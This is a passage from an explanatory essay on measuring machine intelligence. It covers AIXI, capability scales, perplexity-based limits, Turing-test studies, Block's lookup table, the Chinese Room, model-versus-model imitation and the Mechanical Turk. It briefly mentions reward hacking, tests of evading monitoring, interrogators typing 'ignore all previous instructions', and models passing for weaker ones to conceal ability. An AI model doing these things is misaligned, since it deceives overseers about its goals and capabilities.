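| Simple | 3 | 1/8 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Complex | 5 | 1/32 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| **Weighted total** | | | **0.119** | **0.106** |

Agent A ranks higher than agent B, even though B is perfect at the complex task and A mostly fails at it. A would rank higher even with a reward of zero on the complex task, because its 0.9 on the simple one adds 0.1125 to its score. This seems backwards to anyone who thinks of intelligence as the ability to do hard things. The full measure is less lopsided than the example, because complex environments far outnumber simple ones and can still carry considerable weight together.

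Simple environments get more weight because of a version of Occam's razor, which holds that an agent that knows nothing about the world should consider simple explanations more likely than complicated ones. The weights also keep the sum finite, which equal weights on infinitely many environments would not do.

K also depends on the programming language used for the descriptions. Changing the language changes every K by at most a fixed number of bits. Theorists often ignore this difference, but a few bits matter a lot when the descriptions are short. If another language swapped the lengths in the example, so that the first environment took 5 bits and the second took 3, agent A would score 0.053 and agent B 0.144, reversing their ranking.

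Many of the environments also interest no one. Genewein and colleagues suggest that testers could restrict the measure to tasks that people care about now or may care about later, or give those tasks more weight. That would make the score more useful, but somebody would have to choose the tasks, which the measure was supposed to avoid.

### AIXI, the upper limit

AIXI, an agent that Hutter defined mathematically, has the highest possible Legg-Hutter score. It treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about the world it is in and gives simpler ones a higher starting probability. After each observation, it uses Bayes' rule to raise the probability of the hypotheses that predicted the observation well and lower the others. It then chooses the action with the highest expected long-run reward, averaged over the remaining hypotheses.

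AIXI needs no separate instruction to explore. If it would probably learn something useful by trying an unfamiliar lever, the expected reward for trying it already includes the value of that information. It stops experimenting with the lever once it is sure enough what the lever does. No agent has a higher average reward across all environments, although a specialist can always do better in the one it was made for.

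Nobody can build AIXI, because it is uncomputable. No program can find the shortest description of every environment, for much the same reason that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. The Legg-Hutter score is also uncomputable, so nobody can calculate it exactly for a chatbot or a person. Researchers have written programs that approximate AIXI and improve with more computation, but the straightforward versions need enormously more of it for small gains.

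AIXI is a learning method that starts with no data, so comparing it directly with a trained language model would be unfair. Genewein and colleagues say AIXI should be compared with the model's architecture and training procedure, or the trained model with an AIXI that has seen the same data. AIXI also can't represent a world that contains itself, because it models only computable environments and is itself uncomputable. A recent extension of the theory tries to fix this.

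AIXI shows that the scale has a top and that a machine there would still have limits. Any superintelligence people could build would have to wait for slow experiments and could not send signals faster than light. Anyone who claims a machine can answer every possible question is wrong, whatever evidence they offer.

### Criteria that someone could test

An uncomputable measure is of little use for testing real systems. In *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, Chojecki (2025) tries to replace loosely defined labels with numerical requirements. The scale is named after the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev, who ranked civilisations by how much energy they could use.

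Chojecki scores a system from 0 to 1 on ten axes, including generality, planning, memory, coordination and economic output, and combines the scores into an index using a weighted geometric mean, which penalises uneven systems. With equal weights, nine scores of 0.9 and one of 0.1 give 0.72, compared with an ordinary average of 0.82. A single zero makes the index zero. The axis for controlling a robot is optional because software without a body would always score zero on it.

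The levels run from fixed automation (AAI-0) to "Full AGI" (AAI-4), which requires parity with human professionals across all families of tasks. Systems from AAI-2 upward must improve themselves. Chojecki measures this as the capability gained per unit of resources spent, so a system that raised its index from 0.60 to 0.66 for $30,000 would have gained 0.02 per $10,000. These systems must also keep most of their performance, without human repairs, while testers change the software around them.

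At AAI-3 and above, a system has to find and adopt a new tool that makes it better. The testers then take the tool away, and the improvement should disappear. They also subtract any improvement in a frozen copy of the system, which is a good safeguard against crediting the system when the test has become easier. In Chojecki's example, the system's score rises from 0.78 to 0.84 while the frozen copy's rises from 0.78 to 0.80, so the system gets credit for 0.04.

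The index can't grade intelligence far above the human level. A score of 1 on an axis typically stands for the performance of a team of experts or the top score on a test, and anything higher also counts as 1. A system twice as good as the experts would therefore get the same score as one a hundred times as good. Superintelligence, AAI-5, needs a separate comparison, in which the system must beat groups of experts by a statistical margin. The size of the margin matters as much as its reliability. A system that won 52 percent of 10,000 contests would almost certainly be better than the experts, but few people would call it a superintelligence.

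Chojecki also proves that, under certain conditions, an AAI-3 system will become AAI-5 over time. The proof doesn't show that any real system meets those conditions, and the paper's experiments use synthetic data.

Imas and colleagues compare an AI with the teams that people can form. Their economic model gives each worker a score for each ability. A coder scores 9 for coding and 1 for writing, and a writer scores the reverse. Overall competence is the harmonic mean of the scores, which a low score pulls down sharply, so either worker alone has a competence of only 1.8. A team with equal numbers of both averages 5 on each skill and has a competence of 5. An AI that scored 4 on both would have a competence of 4, more than either worker alone but less than the team.

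The set of all averages that human teams can reach is the convex hull of the individual profiles, the shape a rubber band would make if someone stretched it around them on a graph. An AI inside this shape is a "minimal AGI". An AI that exceeds every point of it on every ability is superintelligent. An AI that scored 6 on both skills would be neither, since it would be outside the shape but still worse than the coder at coding. (The looser wording in the paper's worked example could still make it a minimal AGI.)

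The bar for superintelligence is lower than it sounds. To exceed every possible team average, the AI only has to beat the best coder at coding, the best writer at writing, and the best coordinator at coordinating, because a team's average can't be higher than its best member's score. In the model, 20,000 copies of such an AI would outproduce any 20,000 people, but a single copy might produce less than a large team. Genewein and colleagues allow one superintelligence to consist of millions of copies, so the same AI might also meet their standard if it could run enough copies fast enough.

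Coordination is a separate ability in the model because it determines whether extra copies help. In human teams, each new member eventually adds more meetings than output. In the worked example, output per person peaks in a group of six coders. Above a certain level of coordination, output per worker keeps rising however large the group becomes, and an AI in that example must pass this level to be superintelligent. Testers could check whether an AI has passed it by running 10, 100 and 1,000 copies and measuring the output per copy. The paper's numbers are invented for illustration and are not meant as forecasts.

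SuperARC, a test by Hector Zenil and colleagues, does not measure systems against people. King's College London's *New study introduces a test for artificial superintelligence* (2025) explains that the test treats intelligence as a kind of compression, the ability to find a short program that reproduces some data and predicts what comes next. Given a hundred digits that alternate between 0 and 1, a system could write a program that prints all hundred or one that repeats "01" fifty times. Both programs are correct, but only the second shows that the system has found the pattern.

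The leading language models of early 2025 mostly gave the first kind of answer, and some newer versions did worse than older ones. Zenil's team concluded that such models were far from AGI or superintelligence. That was a reasonable reading of their test, but the results are more than a year and a half old. Models have since made large gains on other tests of finding hidden rules, such as ARC-AGI-2.

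A high score on SuperARC would not establish superintelligence either. Without human scores, nobody can tell whether a system is above the human level, and a program might compress short sequences very well but be useless at everything else. Zenil also founded a company that applies what King's College London calls superintelligence to healthcare, and the team recommends combining language models with the kind of symbolic methods it works on. These are good reasons to want other groups to repeat the test, though they don't make it wrong.

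### Perplexity as a yardstick

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), Jakub Pachocki proposes a much simpler measure that also depends on prediction. He argues that developers should compare models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text it hasn't seen. Lower is better. Perplexity is usually given as log-perplexity, or loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave each token that actually came next.

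GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is standard, GPT-3.5 typically gave the right token a probability of about 37 percent. OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76, or 47 percent. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be.

The text for this test is OpenAI's internal code. Outside developers are therefore unlikely to have trained on it, but outsiders also can't check the figures.

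Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross them until people can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Eight days later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman's *People must remain in control of the future*, published by OpenAI, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes that Pachocki's proposal doesn't specify the safety milestone or who would verify it.

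Perplexity is an odd choice for measuring how far AI exceeds people, because people are bad at predicting tokens. In 2022, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that people were worse at it than even fairly small language models. By this measure, AI passed the human level before ChatGPT. A limit of 0.70 could still be useful as a warning, but it would rest on a guess about what models can do at that point, and it wouldn't by itself show how far they are from human ability.

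Comparing companies is also difficult. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief made this objection, and Pachocki himself says developers use different test data. Even on the same text, the score depends on how a model divides it into tokens. If one model splits a passage into 25 tokens with an average loss of 0.8, and another splits it into 20 tokens with an average loss of 1.0, both have a total loss of 20. They predict the passage equally well, but the first appears better because its average loss is lower. Measuring loss per character would fix this tokenization problem.

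Perplexity also doesn't reflect what happens after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. But GPT-5, released between the two, got more than twice GPT-4's AGI Score.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made this a central objection in a reply on December 4. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) praised OpenAI for sharing its data, published Anthropic's own loss curve, and called loss an excellent research tool for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining. But reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to solve problems and carry out tasks, can make the model much more capable without changing its loss. *Anthropic 回应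 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report from IT之家, gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, with capability scores from an index Anthropic uses internally.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the stronger model. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet show the same pattern, with almost identical losses but scores of 130, 133 and 140.

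Kaplan also thinks developers could easily game a limit on loss. For example, they could stop pretraining just short of it and put the remaining effort into reinforcement learning. This might make models less safe, because badly designed rewards can train a model to maximize its score instead of doing what people want.

Pachocki had already conceded that perplexity doesn't capture gains from reasoning and proposed using it alongside other measurements, so the two disagree less than the exchange suggests. Kaplan would put more weight on tests of finished models, including whether they can evade monitoring. He would also put more weight on independent auditors inside the companies and a delay before a new model helps build the next one. A developer would find it harder to game all of these at once. However, most of them measure how dangerous a system is or how well people can control it, which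 may be more useful to know than how far its intelligence exceeds ours.

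## Could a system imitate intelligence perfectly without having it?

If intelligence is a matter of what a system can do, then a system that imitates it perfectly is intelligent. But some philosophers argue that a machine could in principle give intelligent answers to every question without thinking, or at least without understanding what it wrote. Much of this dispute grew out of a test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950.

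### Turing's imitation game

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) thought the question "Can machines think?" was too vague to discuss, so he replaced it with a game. A man and a woman answer written questions from an interrogator in another room, who has to work out which is which. The woman tries to help the interrogator and the man tries to mislead them. Then a machine takes the man's place. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before.

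The idea of testing machines by conversation is much older. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* quotes a passage in which René Descartes grants that a machine might utter words but denies that it could ever give a sensible answer to whatever people said to it.

Turing also predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of choosing correctly after five minutes of questioning. People often treat this forecast as the pass mark. In 2014, for example, the organisers of one event announced that a chatbot had passed because it fooled enough judges in five minutes. The chatbot posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which made its strange answers easier to excuse.

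A machine has to hide some of its abilities to do well in Turing's test. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764 and, after about 30 seconds, gets the answer 105621, which is 100 too low. A machine that gave the right answer instantly would reveal that it was a machine. Pantsar (2025), in *Intelligence is not deception*, asks why anyone would connect intelligence with the ability to deceive. A machine that solved famous open problems and freely admitted to being a machine would fail the test every time.

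Turing recognized that machines might think in ways very unlike people, and he called this a very strong objection to his imitation game. He answered that the objection needn't trouble anyone if a machine could play the game well. Failing the game therefore shows very little about whether a machine can think, so the dispute is about what passing it shows.

### Recent Turing tests

In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) have now published in full the experiments behind GPT-4.5's 2025 result, in which judges took it for the human 73 percent of the time. Each interrogator chatted with a person and a machine at the same time, on a split screen, for up to five minutes. The 284 participants, who were undergraduates and paid online workers, played 1,023 games.

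GPT-4.5 did this well only when it was prompted to play an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture. With a plainer prompt, which gave it some background and instructions to convince the interrogator that it was human, its rate fell to 36 percent. Jones and Bergen also included ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple keyword rules. Interrogators usually spotted it, so they weren't just guessing. In a later study with 15-minute games, GPT-5 still fooled interrogators more than half the time.

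Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, got a very different result. They set no time limit, kept the players in controlled rooms, and also ran Turing's original game with a man imitating a woman. Interrogators identified GPT-4-Turbo in 36 of 37 games, but identified the man and woman correctly in only 16 of 37. Temtsin and colleagues suggest that short time limits may explain why models pass elsewhere, but their data give this little support, because game length had no significant effect on accuracy. GPT-4-Turbo is also an old model, and the prompt told it to answer in formal language, which probably made it harder to pass for a student.

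A Finnish test also had no time limit, but the machine passed. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) expected ChatGPT 5.2 to struggle because it had relatively little Finnish text to train on and everyday Finnish differs a lot from formal Finnish. They gave the model the same description of the experiment as the human players and had it write its own prompt. Of 36 judges, 17 chose correctly, 16 chose wrongly and three were undecided.

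| Study | Machine | Time limit | Games | Judges who took the machine for the human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Bergen | GPT-4.5, with persona | 5 minutes | 254 | 73% |
| | LLaMa-3.1-405B, with persona | 5 minutes | 247 | 56% |
| | ELIZA | 5 minutes | 133 | 23% |
| | GPT-5, with persona | 15 minutes | 150 | 59% |
| | ELIZA | 15 minutes | 95 | 17% |
| Temtsin and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | None | 37 | 3% |
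| Segersven and Henttonen | ChatGPT 5.2 | None | 36 | 44% |

A machine usually passes if judges do not do significantly better than chance, a standard that is easier to meet in a small study. With ten games, a machine would pass even if judges caught it eight times. In the Finnish test, the results among judges who reached a decision are consistent with a true accuracy of about 35 to 67 percent. GPT-4.5's result is much stronger evidence, because over hundreds of games judges picked it as the human more often than they picked the real person.

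But the interrogators mostly weren't testing its intelligence. They asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12 percent of the games. They made small talk far more often, and they often based their verdicts on style. The Finnish judges who relied on slang, grammar and typos were wrong more often than right. Jones and Bergen's interrogators did best when they typed nonsense or told the other player to ignore all previous instructions, though few tried either. Some took ELIZA for a person because they thought an AI wouldn't be so rude.

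Passing therefore shows that a model can match a judge's idea of a person for as long as the game lasts. That ability is real and useful for fraud, but passing is only a rough guide to intelligence. A new prompt roughly doubled GPT-4.5's score and presumably didn't make the model twice as intelligent. Chen and colleagues were right to put conversation on the lowest tier of their evidence for AGI.

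Judges who know the person being imitated may be harder to fool. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built to imitate one of the paper's authors, using ten years of that author's private messages. Friends and colleagues preferred it to a human friend doing the same impression in 7 of 10 rounds, but they chose the real author over the system in 13 of 20. With so few rounds, both results could be due to chance. An earlier study cited in the paper found that such imitations failed with acquaintances but did far better with strangers.

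### Block's lookup table

Better judges and longer games would fix many of these problems. In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, argued that one problem would remain however good the test became. To avoid any dispute over gullible judges, Block removed them. He took the view he was attacking to be that conversational intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to anything anyone might say, including questions that nobody ever asks. His argument against it goes roughly like this:

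1. If intelligence is just the capacity to reply sensibly to anything, every machine with that capacity is intelligent.
2. People can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is finite.
3. A big enough team could in principle list every conversation in which one party always replies sensibly. To keep the replies consistent, the team might write what one particular person would say, such as Block's imaginary Aunt Bertha.
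4. A very simple machine could use the list. Each time the interrogator types a sentence, it finds the conversations that begin with everything typed so far, picks one at random and prints the next line.
5. This machine would reply sensibly to anything for an hour, yet it "has the intelligence of a toaster".
6. The capacity to reply sensibly is therefore not enough for intelligence. It also matters how the machine produces its replies.

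The argument is a problem for Chalmers's measure of intelligence as well as for the Turing test. Chalmers considers both what a system has done and what it would do, and Block's machine passes on both. Block also thinks the same method would work for a robot, because its senses could deliver only a finite number of different inputs in a given time.

One objection to the fifth step is that people program every computer, so by this reasoning no computer could be intelligent. Block replies that engineers could give a machine general methods for learning and solving problems, and the intelligence it then showed would be its own. By contrast, if the lookup machine makes a clever pun, someone on the team has already thought of that pun as a reply to that exact conversation.

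Block compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once, taking black against one and white against the other. He uses each grandmaster's moves against the other, so the grandmasters are really playing each other. The man looks like a genius without needing to know much chess.

*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a 2005 reply, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner workings, shows that it isn't intelligent. The argument has some merit, since a fixed list can't discuss this morning's news. But Block anticipated this example and suggested that the team imitate a Robinson Crusoe, who would still be intelligent after 25 years without news.

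McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, raises a harder case. Instead of having people write the table, a programmer starts with a working computer model of a human mind and speeds it up by storing all its answers in advance. McDermott argues that anyone who would grant mental states to the original program should grant them to the faster version, so nobody can simply dismiss the table as unintelligent. This seems doubtful. A printed table of logarithms gives the same answers as the calculation that produced it, but looking up a number doesn't repeat the calculation.

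### The size of the table

Nobody could build Block's machine. Suppose a conversation has only 1,000 characters, about half a page, and uses 30 symbols (the letters, a space and a little punctuation). Each position can hold any of the 30 symbols, so there are 30^1000 possible conversations, or about 10^1477. The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms, so even if every atom could store a whole conversation, there would be room for only one in every 10^1397 conversations.

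Block discusses this objection himself, with a slightly larger number. He supposes that there are 10^15 meaningful 20-word sentences and that an hour's conversation contains 100 of them, which gives 10^1500 possible conversations.

The 30-symbol count is too high because most of the strings are gibberish and the machine needs only one reply to each thing the interrogator might say. Around 1950, the mathematician Claude Shannon estimated that ordinary English carries about one bit per character, equivalent to a choice between two options. If the interrogator types half of the 1,000 characters, that leaves 2^500 possibilities, or about 10^150, which is far fewer than before but still too many to store. The interrogator's side of the conversation passes 10^80 possibilities after about 266 characters, or about 50 words.

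The programmers can't safely leave gibberish out of the table either, because an interrogator could hit 55 keys at random and ask the machine to type them backwards. A sensible person could do this easily, but the table would need a separate entry for each of about 10^81 sequences.

The computer scientist Stuart Shieber uses the size of the table to defend Turing's test. His 2007 paper *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* treats the test as an interactive proof, an exchange in which unpredictable questions make successful cheating extremely unlikely, though still logically possible. A machine that could handle only half of all possible conversations would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting through ten random ones. Any table that fits in the universe covers far less than half, so a machine that keeps passing almost certainly has some compact way of producing its replies.

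Shieber (2014) argues in *There can be no Turing-Test–passing memorizing machines* that search time also limits the table's size, because signals can't travel faster than light. If the machine has to answer within ten seconds, every entry must be within five light-seconds, or about 1.5 million kilometres. A table that fits in that space is much smaller than one that could fill the universe.

Shieber's defence depends on questions that the machine's builders can't predict. If they knew the ten conversations in advance, they would need only a very small table.

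Another computer scientist, Hector Levesque, makes the point with arithmetic. He imagines a book that lets someone who can't add give the correct sum of any twenty ten-digit numbers. A book that lists every sum would need 10^200 entries, so it can't exist. A book that explains how to carry digits from one column to the next would need only a page or two, but anyone who followed it would be adding. Levesque concludes that the imaginary book misleads people because they picture one that could fit on a shelf, and the only book that small would teach its reader how to add.

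Scott Aaronson, who works on computational complexity, points out that almost any finite behaviour is computable in principle, so knowing that some program could imitate a person isn't very informative. Knowing how the program's size and running time grow as the conversation gets longer is much more informative. A lookup table grows exponentially because each extra character multiplies the number of entries, whereas a brain doesn't need to double in size for every extra word it hears. Aaronson thinks philosophers should treat this difference in growth as a difference in kind, not a practical detail.

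Block would answer that none of this affects his conclusion, because he was attacking a definition of intelligence, which one imaginary counterexample is enough to refute. He also speculated that matter might be infinitely divisible somewhere in the universe, in which case the whole table could fit inside something the size of a human head.

Block's point about the definition still holds, since the table would behave intelligently although nothing in it would be thinking. But it gives almost no reason to suspect that a real machine works this way. LLaMa-3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters, or about 6.5 trillion bits at 16 bits each. A table of that size couldn't hold an entry for every possible sequence of ten keystrokes, because there are about 590 trillion of them. So when the model responds sensibly to a long conversation that nobody has had before, it must be working out its replies in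 some way.

It might still be working them out badly. Block suggested a more practical machine that combines a small table with tricks like ELIZA's. It only has to do as well as ordinary people, who misread questions and get bored. McDermott rules out such hybrids because the original argument needs a complete table. But a hybrid is closer to what someone trying to fake intelligence would build, and arguments about the size of the universe don't rule it out. Unlike the complete table, it would fail on some questions, so a good enough examiner could expose it.

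### Searle's Chinese Room

Block thought that a machine with the right internal processes could be intelligent. John Searle went further in 1980 and argued that running a program can never be enough for understanding.

Searle imagines himself in a room with boxes of Chinese characters and a rulebook in English. He knows no Chinese. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese, and he follows the rules to choose which characters to pass back. The rules are so good that the people outside take him for a native speaker, but he still doesn't understand the questions or his answers. A computer following the same rules would do only what Searle does, so it wouldn't understand Chinese either.

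*Term Paper Topics*, a philosophy course page from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, gives a more formal version. Thoughts are about things by their own nature, whereas marks on paper are about things only because people take them to be. Shuffling symbols by rule produces only the second kind of meaning, and computation is just that shuffling, so computation can't amount to thought. Most of the dispute is over whether symbol shuffling is limited in this way, as the room is supposed to show.

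The best-known reply is that Searle, the man in the room, is only one part of the system. No single neuron understands English, and perhaps the man, the rulebook and the notes together understand Chinese even though the man alone doesn't. Searle answers that he could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors, so that the whole system was inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply say that one brain could then contain two sets of abilities, including an understanding of Chinese that the English speaker isn't aware of.

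Others would put the program in a robot with cameras and hands, so that the symbol for "hamburger" had some connection with hamburgers. Searle says the cameras would only send more symbols into the room. Another group suggests a program that simulates every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle replies that a man opening and closing valves in a vast network of water pipes could copy the pattern of firing neurons, and neither he nor the pipes would understand Chinese.

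The speed of the room also affects the intuition. A language model does about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it writes. Someone who worked through LLaMa-3.1-405B by hand at one operation a second would need almost 26,000 years per token. Levesque used his example of the addition book against Searle for a similar reason. People who feel sure that a man with a rulebook understands nothing are imagining a rulebook very different from one that would work. This makes the intuition less trustworthy, but it doesn't refute Searle, since a slow process might lack understanding too.

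Even if Searle is right, the room isn't a fake by any definition based on capability, because his argument assumes that its answers are good. A Chinese speaker who asks about a contract gets sound advice whether or not anything in the room understands it. Searle's argument and Feser's claim that computers never respond to meaning both bear on whether a machine understands, and perhaps on how people should treat it, but neither implies that it will get any particular question wrong.

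### Ranking machines by imitation

The judge in an imitation game doesn't have to be a person. In *Beyond pass or fail* (2026), GPT-4 and GPT-5 acted as interrogators alongside people. Mitropolsky's *What is Intelligence?* (2026) lets any two agents play, with one imitating the other. Turing had already imagined a digital computer that mimicked another machine so well that nobody could tell them apart.

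Suppose B is the judge. Half the time, B talks to another copy of B. The other half, it talks to A, which has instructions to imitate B. Then B guesses which one it was. A ranks at least as high as B, written A ≥ B, if B guesses correctly with a probability of at most

1/2 + ε.

The margin ε (epsilon) is how much better than a coin toss B can do before A fails. If ε is 0.05, A passes as long as B is right no more than 55 percent of the time. A ranks strictly higher if it can pass as B but B can't pass as A. Mitropolsky reasons that to pass as B, A must be able to do everything B can do, at least as far as B can tell. The test also has no fixed set of questions that could leak into the training data.

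For this to work as a ranking, it should be transitive, so that if A ≥ B and B ≥ C, then A ≥ C. This would follow if A could do everything B can, including imitate C. But A has only shown that it can fool B, and C may be a sharper judge.

Mitropolsky proves transitivity for a restricted class of agents in a modified game where the judge can consult a fresh copy of itself. When agents in this class act as judges, they must sometimes tell the other player to imitate some third agent in the class. They must also respond to such a request in the same way whatever came before it. The proof then runs as follows:

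1. When B judges A, it sometimes tells A to imitate C.
2. A's imitation of C must look to B just like B's own, or B would catch A.
3. It must also look the same to C. If C could tell the two apart, B could have a copy of itself imitate C, show it both conversations, and use its verdict to catch A.
4. B's imitation fools C, so A's does too.

Mitropolsky admits that the proof is informal in places, since it shows what B *could* do but not that B would do it often enough. The third step also assumes that B can judge as well as C, but B has only shown that it can answer questions as C does.

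In May, Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues (2026) published the promised experiments and a stricter theorem in *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents*. The theorem includes the missing assumption about judging and shows how the margins combine. Suppose A passes as B with a margin of 0.02, B passes as C with a margin of 0.02, and B asks for an imitation of C in one conversation out of ten. Even if everything else is perfect, the theorem only guarantees that A passes as C with a margin of 0.02/0.1 + 0.02 = 0.22. C might therefore be right 72 percent of the time, which is too often for the imitation to count as successful.

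The experiments pitted nine language models against one another in 2,160 trials. The table shows five of them.

| Model | Fooled the other models | Judged correctly | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.7% | 81.0% | 76.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 72.1% | 77.2% | 74.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 90.7% | 55.0% | 72.9% |
| Grok 4.20 | 56.5% | 57.8% | 57.1% |
| Ministral 8B | 38.0% | 51.0% | 44.5% |

The averages roughly match the models' order on ordinary leaderboards, which is impressive for a game with no set questions. However, with ε at zero, the ordering was just under 60 percent transitive. Some of the intransitivity may be noise, because each pair played only 50 to 80 times, and a model that exactly matched its target would still fail about half the time by chance.

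The models also relied heavily on style. Of the conversations with an identifiable probe, 88.5 percent included questions about identity, formatting or manner, and only 7.2 percent tested knowledge or reasoning without asking such questions. When Mitropolsky and colleagues told the judges to ignore style, most of the results they retested held up, though some changed, especially with Claude Opus 4.6 as judge. So the scores probably measure both ability and familiarity with how other models write.

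### Weak judges and missing information

The definition fails if B is a bad judge. Suppose B is a brilliant mathematician but judges by tossing a coin. It will be right half the time against any opponent, so even ELIZA ranks at least as high as B.

Something like this happened with GPT-5.4, which was the best imitator of the nine and near the top of the leaderboards but was right only 55 percent of the time as a judge. With a margin of 0.05, the average rival therefore ranked at least as high as GPT-5.4. More turns help good judges but not poor ones. When Gemini imitated Claude Opus 4.6, Claude was right 40 percent of the time after one turn and 90 percent after three or more. Ministral 8B hardly ever caught Gemini, however many turns it had.

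The opposite error happens when A is strong but doesn't know enough about B. Mitropolsky and colleagues give the example of a B whose copies all share a password. If B asks for it, A will fail, however intelligent A is. They solve this by letting A question a copy of B before the game starts, so that A can ask for the password too.

Letting the imitator question a copy of the model it was imitating helped in some cases. Claude could usually spot Gemini's imitation of Claude before Gemini had done this, but hardly ever afterwards. Gemini's imitation of Mistral Large got worse, though, perhaps because Gemini copied quirks from one conversation and exaggerated them.

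Missing information makes it harder for a weak system to pose as a stronger one, while a poor judge makes it easier. If the stronger system is the judge and asks for something only it can do, such as proving a hard theorem, the impostor fails however well it copies the stronger system's style. A customer who wants to know whether a product is a superintelligence has no such judge, and no genuine superintelligence to compare the product with.

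Mitropolsky and colleagues also tried a version in which a third model judges, which is closer to the customer's position. In a small pilot, Claude Opus 4.6 could still rank the other models with a margin as wide as 0.3, but DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3 32B couldn't rank them at any margin above zero. A weak model posing as a strong one would probably have a good chance of fooling either of those two.

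Concealment looks easier, because A ≥ B means that A can pass for B when B is the judge. GPT-5.4 fooled the other models in about 90% of attempts. A system that imitates this well might pass for last year's model, especially if that model were the judge.

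## Can hidden people or staged behaviour pass for advanced AI?

In Turing's game, a machine tries to pass for a person. Someone who wants to fake an advanced AI can do the opposite and have people pass for the machine, a trick much older than the computer.

### The Mechanical Turk

In 1770, the inventor Wolfgang von Kempelen showed the court of Empress Maria Theresa in Vienna a supposed chess-playing machine, a life-sized figure in Turkish dress seated at a cabinet. A person hidden in the cabinet chose the moves. The machine won most of its games, and its opponents eventually included Benjamin Franklin and Napoleon.

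Kempelen opened the cabinet's doors before each show to let the audience look inside. The clockwork they saw went only a third of the way back. The hidden operator had a sliding seat and moved out of sight as Kempelen opened one door after another, while dummy machinery slid into the empty space. Each chess piece had a magnet in its base that attracted another magnet hanging under the board, so the operator could follow the game from below. Working by candlelight, the operator moved a pointer over a second board, and levers moved the figure's arm over the board above.

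Visitors could hold magnets and iron bars near the cabinet, but they learned nothing from this because Kempelen had placed the inner magnets where outside ones didn't disturb them. He had designed the whole inspection, including the order in which the doors were opened, so passing it was weak evidence that nobody was hidden inside.

The Turk could also move a knight around the board so that it visited every square exactly once, starting from any square a spectator chose. Most good players found this hard. The operator had a pegboard marked with a single route, which ended a knight's move from where it began, so he could start at any square and follow the loop around.

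Kempelen and later owners exhibited the machine, with long gaps, until a fire destroyed it in 1854. Many people guessed that it was a hoax, some of them in print by the 1780s, but nobody published a full and accurate explanation until 1857. In 1836, Edgar Allan Poe complained in *Maelzel's Chess-Player* that men of "mechanical genius" still called it a pure machine.

Poe's essay gave several reasons to think a person was operating the Mechanical Turk. Smithsonian Magazine's *Debunking the Mechanical Turk Helped Set Edgar Allan Poe on the Path* recounts one of them, that a pure machine would always win. That was a bad argument, since Deep Blue, which had no hidden operator, lost its first match to Kasparov in 1996. Poe also thought the operator climbed into the figure itself.

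A better clue appears in the New-York Spectator's *Notice of Maelzel's Chess-Player*, a summary of the essay from the same year. Johann Maelzel, who then owned the Turk, travelled with a man named Schlumberger who had no obvious duties and was always missing during games. The exhibitions stopped when Schlumberger fell ill in Richmond, although a real machine would not have needed him. A Baltimore newspaper had also reported that two boys saw Schlumberger climb out of the cabinet.

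The Turk could play only as well as the person inside. In Paris it lost to François-André Philidor, one of the best players of the time, and to several others. Mephisto, a later imitation first shown in 1878, had an operator in another room who controlled the figure through electrical and mechanical connections. Even a thorough search of that machine would have found nobody, and the same is true of any modern AI service that runs over the internet.

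### Kasparov's suspicion of Deep Blue

In 1997, after losing the second game of his rematch with Deep Blue, a real chess computer, Kasparov alleged that a grandmaster had been behind one of its moves. Deep Blue could have won two pawns but instead made a quiet bishop move that left Kasparov with no way to fight back. Chess programs of the time tended to grab material, and many other people also thought the move too sophisticated for a computer.

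The evidence now favours IBM. Near the end of the same game, Deep Blue moved its king to the wrong square, which would have let Kasparov force a draw by checking the king repeatedly. A grandmaster supervising the game might have prevented this mistake, but it is only weak evidence against human help because Kasparov also missed the draw and resigned. IBM at first refused to hand over the machine's logs but later published them. Kasparov went through the games again with modern chess programs, and by 2016 he had changed his mind.

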